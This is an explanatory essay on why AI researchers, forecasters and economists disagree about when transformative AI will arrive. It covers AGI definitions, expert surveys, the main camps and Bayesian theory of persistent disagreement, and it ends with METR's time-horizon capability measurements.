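# Why experts disagree about how near transformative AI is, and how they might come to agree

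## What is in dispute, and between whom

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. AI researchers, forecasters and economists disagree by decades about when it will come, and some doubt that it will come at all. They also disagree about what existing systems can do, though that ought to be easier to settle.

In a survey from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years,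 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it. 52.4% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

With only 103 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the 22.3% (23 people) and nearly ten on the 52.4%. Only about a fifth of the respondents came from North America, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, so the exact shares deserve little weight. Still, 68 respondents said that AGI was already here or would come within five years, and 54 said that it takes a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have said both. Some of them may have answered carelessly, but the two answers are compatible, because a person can think that something essential is missing and also that someone will soon find it.

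### What the words mean

AGI usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, but definitions differ in details that can change whether a model counts as AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) lists four definitions that lead to conflicting conclusions about the same model. OpenAI's is based on economic value, the researcher François Chollet's on how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind's on a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's on how much a system speeds up research.

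Two people can therefore accept every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes two people who come close to this. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness doesn't think even current models qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Agüera y Arcas is judging models by the breadth of what they can do, while Bach is judging them by how efficiently they learn.

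In AI forecasting, a *timeline* is a person's probability distribution over the date of some stated milestone, and the single year in headlines is only a summary of it. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of current and former national security decision-makers, the median best guess for AGI was 2032, but the median date for 90% confidence was 2040. Someone with the same best guess who put more probability on much later dates would hold a quite different view.

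The wording of the question also changes these dates, sometimes by more than the experts differ from one another. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the year by which there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2042. For the automation of every occupation it was 2098, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be fairly close, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. At least some of it seems to come from instability in the respondents' own opinions.

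A *warning sign* is an observable result or event that some people take as evidence that transformative AI is near, and others may not. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did only things for him that he could do himself, though it did them faster. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither executive named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

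Better definitions would reduce the dispute but not end it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from differing definitions, but that a substantial part does not. People with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

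### Four questions that get run together

Arguments about how near transformative AI is tend to mix four questions: how capable AI is now, how fast its capability will grow, how fast it will change society, and how dangerous it is. Answering one doesn't settle the others, and people often talk past each other because they assume it does.

People disagree even about what AI can do now, although the systems are there to inspect. One example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces better AI systems. In the Cybernews survey, 26.2% said that this capability already exists, 35% put it between three and 25 years away, and 2.9% said it would never exist, according to Playtech. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who tests new models, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 against his own definition of AGI, which is being as good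 as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he judged it "almost" AGI. He added that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, which someone else might use as the starting point for defining AGI.

Even one well-placed person's forecast of how fast AI will progress can change considerably in a short time. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years off. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, and by October of that year he was suggesting 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

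Social change is a further step, which Sarma and colleagues split into stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It then enters widely used products and workflows, and only later measurably affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists usually forecast its measurable effects. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

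Experts disagree most about how dangerous advanced AI is. In 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause, before 2050, human extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance between 60 and 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and others said that people know far too little to give any estimate. Since everyone answered the same carefully worded question, differences in vocabulary explain little of this disagreement.

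Surveys on danger can also look more contradictory than they are. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the researchers in a large University College London survey named a threat to human existence as their greatest worry. Yet in the Cybernews survey, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. A person can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud or lost jobs in the meantime. Expectations about speed and danger are related to some extent. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributed 67% of all global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. But a person can consistently expect both rapid progress and a good outcome.

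### The main positions

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion on timelines into three archetypes, which they call scaling maximalists, paradigm shift advocates and economic skeptics. These are a good place to start, but people who expect transformative AI soon now base their case at least as much on AI doing research as on scaling (training models with more computing power and data). The scheme also leaves out people who decline to pick a side.

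**One camp expects transformative AI within years, through automated AI research.** AI systems that are good at coding and research would help build the next generation, which would be better at both, so each round would go faster than the last. The camp expects scaling to produce the first such systems, because model performance has improved predictably over several orders of magnitude of computing power and it sees no principled reason for that to stop. Sarma and colleagues put the camp's date for AGI at the late 2020s or early 2030s, and name the scenario *AI 2027* as its most detailed public statement. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five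 (Fortune, 2026). These predictions are unusually checkable, and the earliest falls due in January 2027.

**Powerful AI, slow social effects.** People in this camp may accept short timelines for the technology itself, but they doubt that it will quickly change the economy. Factories, robots and regulation take time, organisations have to rearrange their work before they benefit from a new tool, and workers and voters can resist. Sarma and colleagues place this camp's economic transformation in the 2040s or later, and the argument that AI is a "normal technology" is the fullest version of the view. How fast AI changes society is a separate question from how fast research advances, so Amodei and a sceptical economist could agree on what a model will be able to do in 2028 and still disagree by decades about when it will transform employment.

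**Current methods lack something essential.** Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that language models which predict text piece by piece cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they have no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan. A 2025 panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave a similar list, according to The Decoder: weak long-term planning, no continual learning, no structured memory of past episodes, and gaps in causal reasoning. Some of these criticisms look weaker now, since by September 2026 Astra could work by itself for days on tasks that cross several trades. Others have held up better. Huxiu notes that Astra discarded the notation it had invented for one task and could not build on it in the next. People who hold this position give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s and beyond. Hassabis partly agrees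 with them, and in April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved, but he still says 2028 or 2029.

**Deliberate wide uncertainty.** Some people give a very broad distribution, and others, like those in the Nordic survey who said that too little is known, refuse to give a number. Neither is the same as expecting nothing to happen. Sarma and colleagues endorse no forecast, and defend this by comparison with military planners, who prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Waiting to adapt as evidence comes in only works if there is time to adapt, as they acknowledge, and there may be very little if the shortest timelines are right.

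These camps only partly match professions and employers. Laboratory leaders tend to expect fast progress and economists tend to expect slow effects. But Hassabis and Amodei, who run rival laboratories, describe the remaining obstacles quite differently, and the most alarmed people in the Nordic survey were mathematicians.

### What consensus could mean

People who hope that the experts will come to agree may have any of four things in mind.

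The most demanding kind of agreement is on probabilities, where everyone has roughly the same timeline for the same milestone. A weaker kind is agreement on *cruxes*, the questions whose answers would change somebody's view on the larger dispute. Sarma and colleagues propose three: whether scaling current methods is enough for AGI, how fast capable AI spreads through the economy, and how fast capability grows once AI contributes to AI research. Two people can accept that list and still have timelines decades apart, but they will know which evidence should change their views.

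Experts would agree on present facts if they gave the same account of what today's systems can do. Whether AGI has arrived is a poor test of such agreement, because people with incompatible definitions can go on arguing whatever the machines do. Huxiu argues that the controversy would have vanished if the threshold had been crossed, and so its persistence shows that AGI is not here, but incompatible definitions could sustain the controversy either way. When Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, 45% of respondents thought it likely and 49% unlikely. Experts are more likely to agree on narrower questions, such as whether a given model can complete a given kind of project unaided.

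Finally, there is agreement on action, which is separate from the other kinds of agreement. A government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast but want opposite policies because they weigh security and innovation differently. People with different forecasts may also want the same policy. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all called for slower development of increasingly capable systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026), while President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would only benefit China. Playtech reports that 39.2% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted frontier development slowed and a further 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Together they form a small majority, although no single danger was the chief worry of more than 37.9% of those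 surveyed.

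## How the same evidence can leave careful people apart

Sarma and colleagues observed that people who share an employer and a body of data often still disagree about AGI. Some of them may be biased or careless, but their disagreement doesn't prove it. Under the standard theory of how to revise beliefs, two people can see the same result, reason about it without a mistake, and end up further apart than they began.

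### Updating from different starting points

A *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the formula that combines them, is simplest when one writes probabilities as odds, so that 20% becomes 1:4, one chance for and four against:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

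Suppose observer A gives a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, and observer B gives a 2% chance. A new AI result comes out, and both judge it three times as likely if transformative AI is that close as if it isn't. A's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%, while B's rise from 1:49 to 3:49, a probability of 6%. The gap between them has grown from 18 percentage points to 37, even though they agree on how strongly the result counts as evidence.

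A's and B's odds both tripled, and A's odds are 12.25 times B's both before and after the result. Percentages compress differences near 0 and 100%, so the same evidence looks much weaker when it moves someone who started near 0%. This is why B seems, from the percentages alone, to have more or less ignored the result. The table shows what happens as more signs of the same strength come in.

| Signs seen | A, ratio of 3 | B, ratio of 3 | Gap in points | B, ratio of 0.8 |
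|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 18 | 2% |
| 1 | 43% | 6% | 37 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 69% | 16% | 54 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 87% | 36% | 52 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 95% | 62% | 33 | 0.8% |

As long as both accept a ratio of 3, the gap between A and B is widest after two signs and then narrows. After four signs A is at 95% and B at 62%, and after six they would be at 99% and 94%. A shared reading of the evidence eventually brings people's estimates together, but for a long stretch before that, a survey would show them moving further apart.

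Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that, once we know whether transformative AI is near, seeing one sign doesn't make the next more likely. AI results often don't meet this condition. For example, one new training method can produce four records across mathematics, coding and biology within a few weeks. If B counts these as one sign because they share a cause, while A counts them as four, B ends at 6% and A at 95%, even though they agree on how strong the evidence from each result is on its own.

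In the last column, B judges the result to be slightly less probable if transformative AI is near than if it is not, with a ratio of 0.8. B's probability now falls to 0.8% while A's rises to 95%, and more results of the same kind push them further apart. Nielsen and Stewart prove in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that shared evidence lowers the more doubtful person's probability and raises the more confident person's exactly when their likelihood ratios fall on opposite sides of 1.

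### Where the likelihood ratio comes from

A person can reasonably treat an impressive AI result as evidence that transformative AI is further off, depending on what else they believe. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both correctly see that white is winning. Alice thinks that Smith has the white pieces and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks that Jones has them and concludes that Jones is.

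Philosophers of science call the general version of this the Duhem-Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine, both of whom Jern and colleagues cite. Every test of a theory also tests auxiliary assumptions, such as assumptions about what the test measures, so someone who doubts the conclusion can give up one of those instead of the theory.

The auxiliary assumption that matters most in interpreting AI results is usually that skill on the test carries over to other work. To see how much can depend on this assumption, suppose A and B agree on every entry in this table, which gives invented probabilities that a model passes some difficult test.

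| | Transformative AI is near | It is not near |
|---|---|---|
| The test reflects general ability | 90% | 25% |
| The test reflects narrow training | 40% | 60% |

In the bottom row, a pass is less likely if transformative AI is near, because a company that had stalled on general ability might put more effort into tasks that a computer can grade. A is 90% sure that the test reflects general ability, and B is 90% sure that it reflects narrow training. A model then passes. For A, the probability of a pass is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85% if transformative AI is near and 28.5% if it is not, so a pass is about 3 times as likely if it is near. For B, the probabilities are 45% and 56.5%, so a pass is only about 0.8 times as likely if it is near.

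So the difference between the columns for B in the earlier table can come entirely from a disagreement about the test. The pass also raises B's confidence that the test is narrow to about 95%. B is following the rule correctly but will look stubborn to A, because each success strengthens the assumption that made B discount it. Another pass on a similar test won't help them agree, but evidence about whether the skill carries over might, because that is what they disagree about.

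Jern and colleagues worked out in general when this can happen. They modeled each situation as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and assumed that two people agree on the network and its conditional probabilities and differ only in their priors. If a person's other beliefs bear on the data only through the hypothesis, the two people must move in the same direction. But they can move in opposite directions if some other factor affects the data by a separate route, as narrow training does here. When Jern and colleagues filled such networks with random probabilities, 20,000 times in each simulation, the two people diverged in 5 to 12% of the trials. Rational polarization is therefore not extremely rare, but one should not normally expect it from shared evidence.

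It is harder to tell whether real people polarize for such good reasons. In a well-known experiment from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't, and both groups came away more convinced. Psychologists took this to be simply irrational. Jern and colleagues reply that readers have a reason to discount the study on the other side if they think that the expert consensus is mistaken and that researchers tend to find what they already believe. In another experiment, people read about a nuclear plant breakdown that the operators safely contained. Supporters of nuclear power became surer that it was safe, and opponents became surer that it was dangerous. That makes sense if supporters expect breakdowns and care about containment, while opponents think a safe plant wouldn't break down at all. Jern and colleagues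 claim only that the data can't rule out that the participants reasoned like this.

For better evidence, they ran their own experiment, controlling what 417 people believed at the start. Participants had to judge which of two classes of disease a patient had, using a chart of how common each disease was and two contradictory test results. In one condition, Bayes' rule implied that they should become more certain of their first judgment. When the experimenters pointed out that the two tests couldn't both be right and made people choose between them, 43% did become more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become less certain. This suggests that people respond to their background beliefs in roughly the right direction, but many don't follow Bayes' rule, and polarized AI experts probably don't all follow it either.

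People who agree on a probability can also come to disagree after seeing the same evidence. Nielsen and Stewart describe two people who both give a 50% chance that a fair coin and some unrelated event will "match", meaning that either the coin lands heads and the event happens, or the coin lands tails and the event doesn't. One of them thinks the event is 10% likely, and the other thinks it is 90% likely. When the coin lands heads, the first person's probability of a match falls to 10% and the second's rises to 90%. Two forecasters with the same median date for AGI could diverge in the same way after the next major result, if they had chosen that date for different reasons.

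### Theorems that guarantee agreement, and their conditions

Mathematicians have proved several times that rational people must come to agree under certain conditions. The proofs are correct, but experts still disagree about AI, so it is worth checking which of the conditions fail.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about the *merging of opinions*. If two people watch the same growing stream of data, and neither treats as impossible anything the other thinks possible, each should be certain that their probabilities for everything still to come will get arbitrarily close, however different they were at the start. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a similar case, in which a sceptic expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time, an optimist expects 89%, and the true figure is 65%. (Strictly, a related theorem covers a coin with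 a fixed bias.) After 600 flips, the largest gap between their probabilities for any event in the future flips has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. By then they differ by only about one percentage point on the next flip, but they are still 23 points apart on some statement about the long run.

The condition about impossibility may fail for some of the 3.9% of researchers in the Cybernews survey who thought that nobody could ever build AGI. If any of them meant a probability of exactly zero, no evidence could change their minds, because zero odds multiplied by any ratio are still zero. Most would presumably accept some tiny probability instead, but Nielsen and Stewart warn that the condition requires more than open-mindedness. When the possibilities form a continuum, as durations do, nobody can give every one of them a positive probability, so to meet the condition two people have to agree in advance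 on which sets of outcomes to rule out.

Two other conditions of the theorem fail more obviously. The first is that everyone sees the same data, but AI companies test models that outsiders haven't seen. The second is an endless stream of data that eventually settles every question. The theorem describes the limit of that stream and doesn't guarantee how close two people will be at any earlier point. The arrival of transformative AI is a single event, so nobody can watch 600 instances of it and then forecast the next, and only the arrival itself would finally settle the matter.

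In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved a better-known theorem about two people who have the same prior but different private information, the reverse of Blackwell and Dubins's assumption of different priors and shared evidence. If the two people's current probabilities for some claim are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

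The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between the two people, meaning that both know the truth lies within it, both know that they both know this, and so on. The first person's probability for the claim must be the same whatever they might have learned within that set, since otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. Under their prior, the claim's probability over the whole set is an average of these identical numbers, so it equals that number too. The same reasoning applies to the second person. Since they share a prior, the claim has only one probability over the set, and their two numbers must be equal.

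Aumann illustrated his theorem with a coin of unknown bias, which two people each toss once in private. If one gets heads and the other tails, the first gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss and the second gives it 1/3. When they exchange numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Reaching agreement is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other made, because a single tail leads to 1/3, but so do three tails and one head. They then have to keep exchanging revised numbers, which the theorem implies will eventually be equal. People who compare AI timelines are usually in this position, since a median of 2032 may rest on years of modelling or on one persuasive blog post.

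Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann gives a small example in which one person puts the probability of an event at 1/2 and the other puts it at 1/3. Each knows the other's number, but the second person can't be sure that the first knows the 1/3 figure.

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found, to his surprise, that the length of the conversation needed is mostly not an obstacle to agreement between rational people. For two people with a common prior to agree within a margin ε with high probability, they must exchange at most of the order of 1/ε² bits. To agree within ten percentage points, that is something like a hundred bits, however much each of them knows. But the procedure he found for people with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/ε⁶, and 1/ε⁶ is already a million for a margin of ten points.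 He called the procedure impractical, though he expected that others could improve it.

Aaronson concluded that the weak point is the assumption of a common prior. Nothing in physics, biology or neuroscience gives reason to expect people to share one, and he observes that a five-year-old at Sunday school isn't updating a universal prior over religions on what the teacher says. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. Aumann also had doubts about this, and remarked that his own theorem might count as evidence against it, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily. He didn't think this conclusive, since they may suspect each other of systematic bias.

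The most serious obstacle to agreement on AI timelines seems to be that people start with different priors. Some start from the history of technology, in which sudden transformations are rare, and others from the growth of computing power, which has been very fast for decades. Both groups can therefore see the same evidence and still disagree.

### Why surprise should not be predictable

Bayes' rule also limits how people can expect their own opinions to change. The probability they hold now must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, calls this Reflection, and mathematicians call it the martingale property. If A knew that next year's evidence would on average justify 30%, A would already have a reason to believe 30%, and today's 20% would be a mistake.

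Suppose that a model will pass a certain test with 60% probability if transformative AI is near, and with 20% probability if it isn't, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. If A starts out 20% confident that transformative AI is near, A should expect a pass with 28% probability. A pass would raise A's confidence to 43%, and a failure would lower it to 11%. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 20%, because the rise is larger than the fall but less likely.

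Over five years, the average forecast for AGI on the site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. A long run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove that anyone was irrational, because the evidence may have been surprising each time. But a forecaster who could tell that their estimate would be lower in a year should have lowered it already.

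Aaronson imagines Bob giving useful quantum computers a 5% chance by 2050, and Alice telling him that she gives them 90%. If they share a prior and are both rational, Reflection implies that Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average. Almost nobody goes into an argument expecting that. In adversarial collaborations about AI risk, which are studies that opponents design together, participants have changed their estimates far less than that.

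Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, gave practical advice based on the same principle. On 22 December 2024, after an AI had made a large leap on mathematics benchmarks, he asked people to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He wrote that they would predictably get that news at some point, so they could feel that way now. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the exchange in his newsletter, thezvi.

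The advice is sound for someone who really was sure that the proof would come. If a person is 95% certain that an event will happen, seeing it happen can multiply their probability for any other claim by at most 1/0.95, so a probability of 20% could rise only to about 21%. A person who is shaken by such news either wasn't that certain or had never worked out what it implied.

But "at some point" leaves out the date, which can be most of the evidence about a timeline. Suppose an AI proof of a famous conjecture is almost certain to come eventually, whether or not transformative AI is within ten years, but the chance of a proof in the next two years is 30% if transformative AI is that close and 3% if it isn't. Then the fact that a proof comes eventually has a likelihood ratio of about 1, while a proof within two years has a ratio of 10, enough to take A from 20% to 71%. Two years without a proof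 would take A down to 15%. Mowshowitz made much the same correction four days after Yudkowsky's post. He wrote that one should feel the shock now, take a little of it back as the expected date slips, and keep some for when that date suddenly gets closer. Forecasters were still expecting the proof around 2035 when it came in November 2026, so even people who had thought it inevitable had reason to update.

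Dorst argues that real people violate Reflection all the time and aren't always wrong to. He could predict that reading Steven Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and reading Thomas Piketty would make him less so, and he read both. He also cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose between Harvard and Oxford as a student and could have foreseen that the choice would decide his opinion on a disputed question about language. Somebody choosing today between a job at an AI company and a doctorate in economics could probably predict how each would change their timeline.

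In the example of the two observers with different ratios, an outsider who knows what the test result will be can predict that A and B will move apart, but neither of them can expect their own probability to move in a particular direction. According to Dorst, such an expectation can be rational only if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that people can't be sure how they ought to respond to it. His example is a word with missing letters, where the question is whether any word fits. A person who finds one is certain. A person who doesn't should stay near 50%, because they may have missed it. On average, then, their confidence goes up. Dorst argues that, in the same way, people whose background beliefs help them spot flaws in the opposing side's arguments can drift further toward their own side, even though each step looks like an improvement in accuracy. This is a plausible account of what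 happens when AI optimists and sceptics go through each other's papers. The drift can still be harmful, because a series of steps that each look sensible can lead to a conclusion the person would have rejected at the start.

### Whether to move toward an equally informed opponent

Suppose that A and B have shared all their evidence and consider each other equally able. Epistemologists disagree about what they should do next.

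Those who favour *conciliation* think that both people should move toward each other's view. In the usual example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets 43 dollars and the other 45. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident. The philosopher David Christensen, whom Nielsen and Stewart quote, says more generally that a peer's disagreement is evidence that one has misinterpreted the original evidence. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, whom Econlib excerpts, make the related argument that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows, and that ignoring it throws information away.

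The opposing side, often called *steadfast*, replies that disagreement doesn't have to mean anyone made a mistake. Unlike a restaurant bill, which has one correct total, evidence about AI may not single out one correct probability. In that case, as Nielsen and Stewart point out, two people can share all the evidence and still differ without either making a mistake. After one result, A is at 43% and B is at 6%, and neither will find an error in the other's arithmetic. Steadfast philosophers add that if one person did reason correctly, the evidence still supports that person's conclusion, however many clever people misread it.

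Conciliators can ask where the priors came from. Aaronson, drawing on Cowen and Hanson, asks how much confidence people should have in an opinion if they know that with different genes they would have held the opposite one. He answers, rather strangely, by comparing priors to character. In his example, Julius Caesar gave a low probability to being killed on the Ides of March because a Caesar who gave it a high one would have been someone else. This may explain why people keep their priors, but it gives them little reason to trust those priors on a question of fact.

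Nobody knows how much of a disagreement about AI comes from different priors, private information or mistakes. Aumann thought that reconciling probabilities made sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if the differences were innate. Since some of the disagreement almost certainly comes from private information or mistakes, it seems right for each side to move somewhat toward the other, even for people inclined to hold their views when peers disagree.

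How much is less clear, because there is more than one way to split the difference. The average of A's 20% and B's 2% is 11%, but the geometric average of their odds is 1:14, or about 7%. An advantage of the geometric method is that A and B get the same answer whether they compromise before or after seeing a shared result. If the result triples the odds, they reach 18% either way. Averaging the percentages gives 27% if they compromise first and 24% if they see the result first.

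In the Forethought essay, Ord applies the conciliatory argument to AI. He thinks people should stop asking whether timelines are short or long and instead hold a broad distribution over possible dates. Someone confident in a narrow range of years would have to think it very unlikely that any of their peers sees the matter more clearly, even though a peer, by definition, does so about half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

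Ord also argues that the experts' own distributions are already broad. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and is a leading advocate of short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050, and he gives only a 27% chance that it will happen by 2028, his most likely year. In 2023 Kokotajlo, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped considerably. Kokotajlo's has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He suspects that people disagree in public partly because they are describing different parts of similar distributions. One person emphasises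 that the world could change within a few years, and another that it will more likely take ten or twenty, but someone with a broad distribution can believe both.

This argument is persuasive against anyone who firmly predicts a particular year. It is weaker against someone who has examined the opposing arguments in detail and found them poor, because the claim that peers are right half the time assumes that they are still peers on this question. Counting the people on each side may also mislead, since colleagues who have read the same few papers haven't formed their opinions independently.

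The main objection in the online discussion of the essay accepted the broad distribution but disputed Ord's conclusion. He had argued that people should hedge against early arrival but also do more work that takes five years or longer to produce results, such as founding research fields or writing books. A commenter replied that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, where work has more leverage because fewer people have prepared for an early arrival, it is the more dangerous case, and plans are easier to make for a world that still resembles the present one. The commenter also thought that work aimed at short timelines remains fairly useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes early. The same person gave a 50% chance to the full automation of AI research within five years, and said that deferring to other experts barely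 changed that figure.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the claim about leverage and separates it from the question of how probable each timeline is. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio. He estimates that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so by his reckoning a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value.

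## What capability measurements show and leave open

The two observers in the last section disagreed about whether a test reflected general ability or narrow training. The real dispute about AI progress centres on a similar test. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes a chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, which has risen exponentially since 2019. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that industry leaders, safety organisations and policy analysts all cite the chart as evidence of rapid growth, but its critics think it shows little about real work.

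### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. This length indicates how hard the task is, and the AI usually finishes in much less time.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks, nearly all in software and AI research. For example, picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes eight hours.

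METR got these times by having skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human attempts.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program graded the results. For every model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

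*probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))*

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero. *h* and β are fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve equals 80%.

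OpenAI's o3, for example, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes in 2025. With natural logarithms and a typical steepness of β = 0.86, its curve passes 80% at 22 minutes and falls to 23% by 440 minutes. Kwa and colleagues generally found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A model with an even chance of success at two-hour tasks may still consistently succeed or fail at many of them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

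The trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates. In the 2025 paper, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. A month of work is 167 hours, about six and a half doublings beyond o3's horizon. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and estimated that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

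Growth has since been faster. In January, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The table gives some of the published 50% horizons, though METR changed its set of tasks during this period.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
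| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

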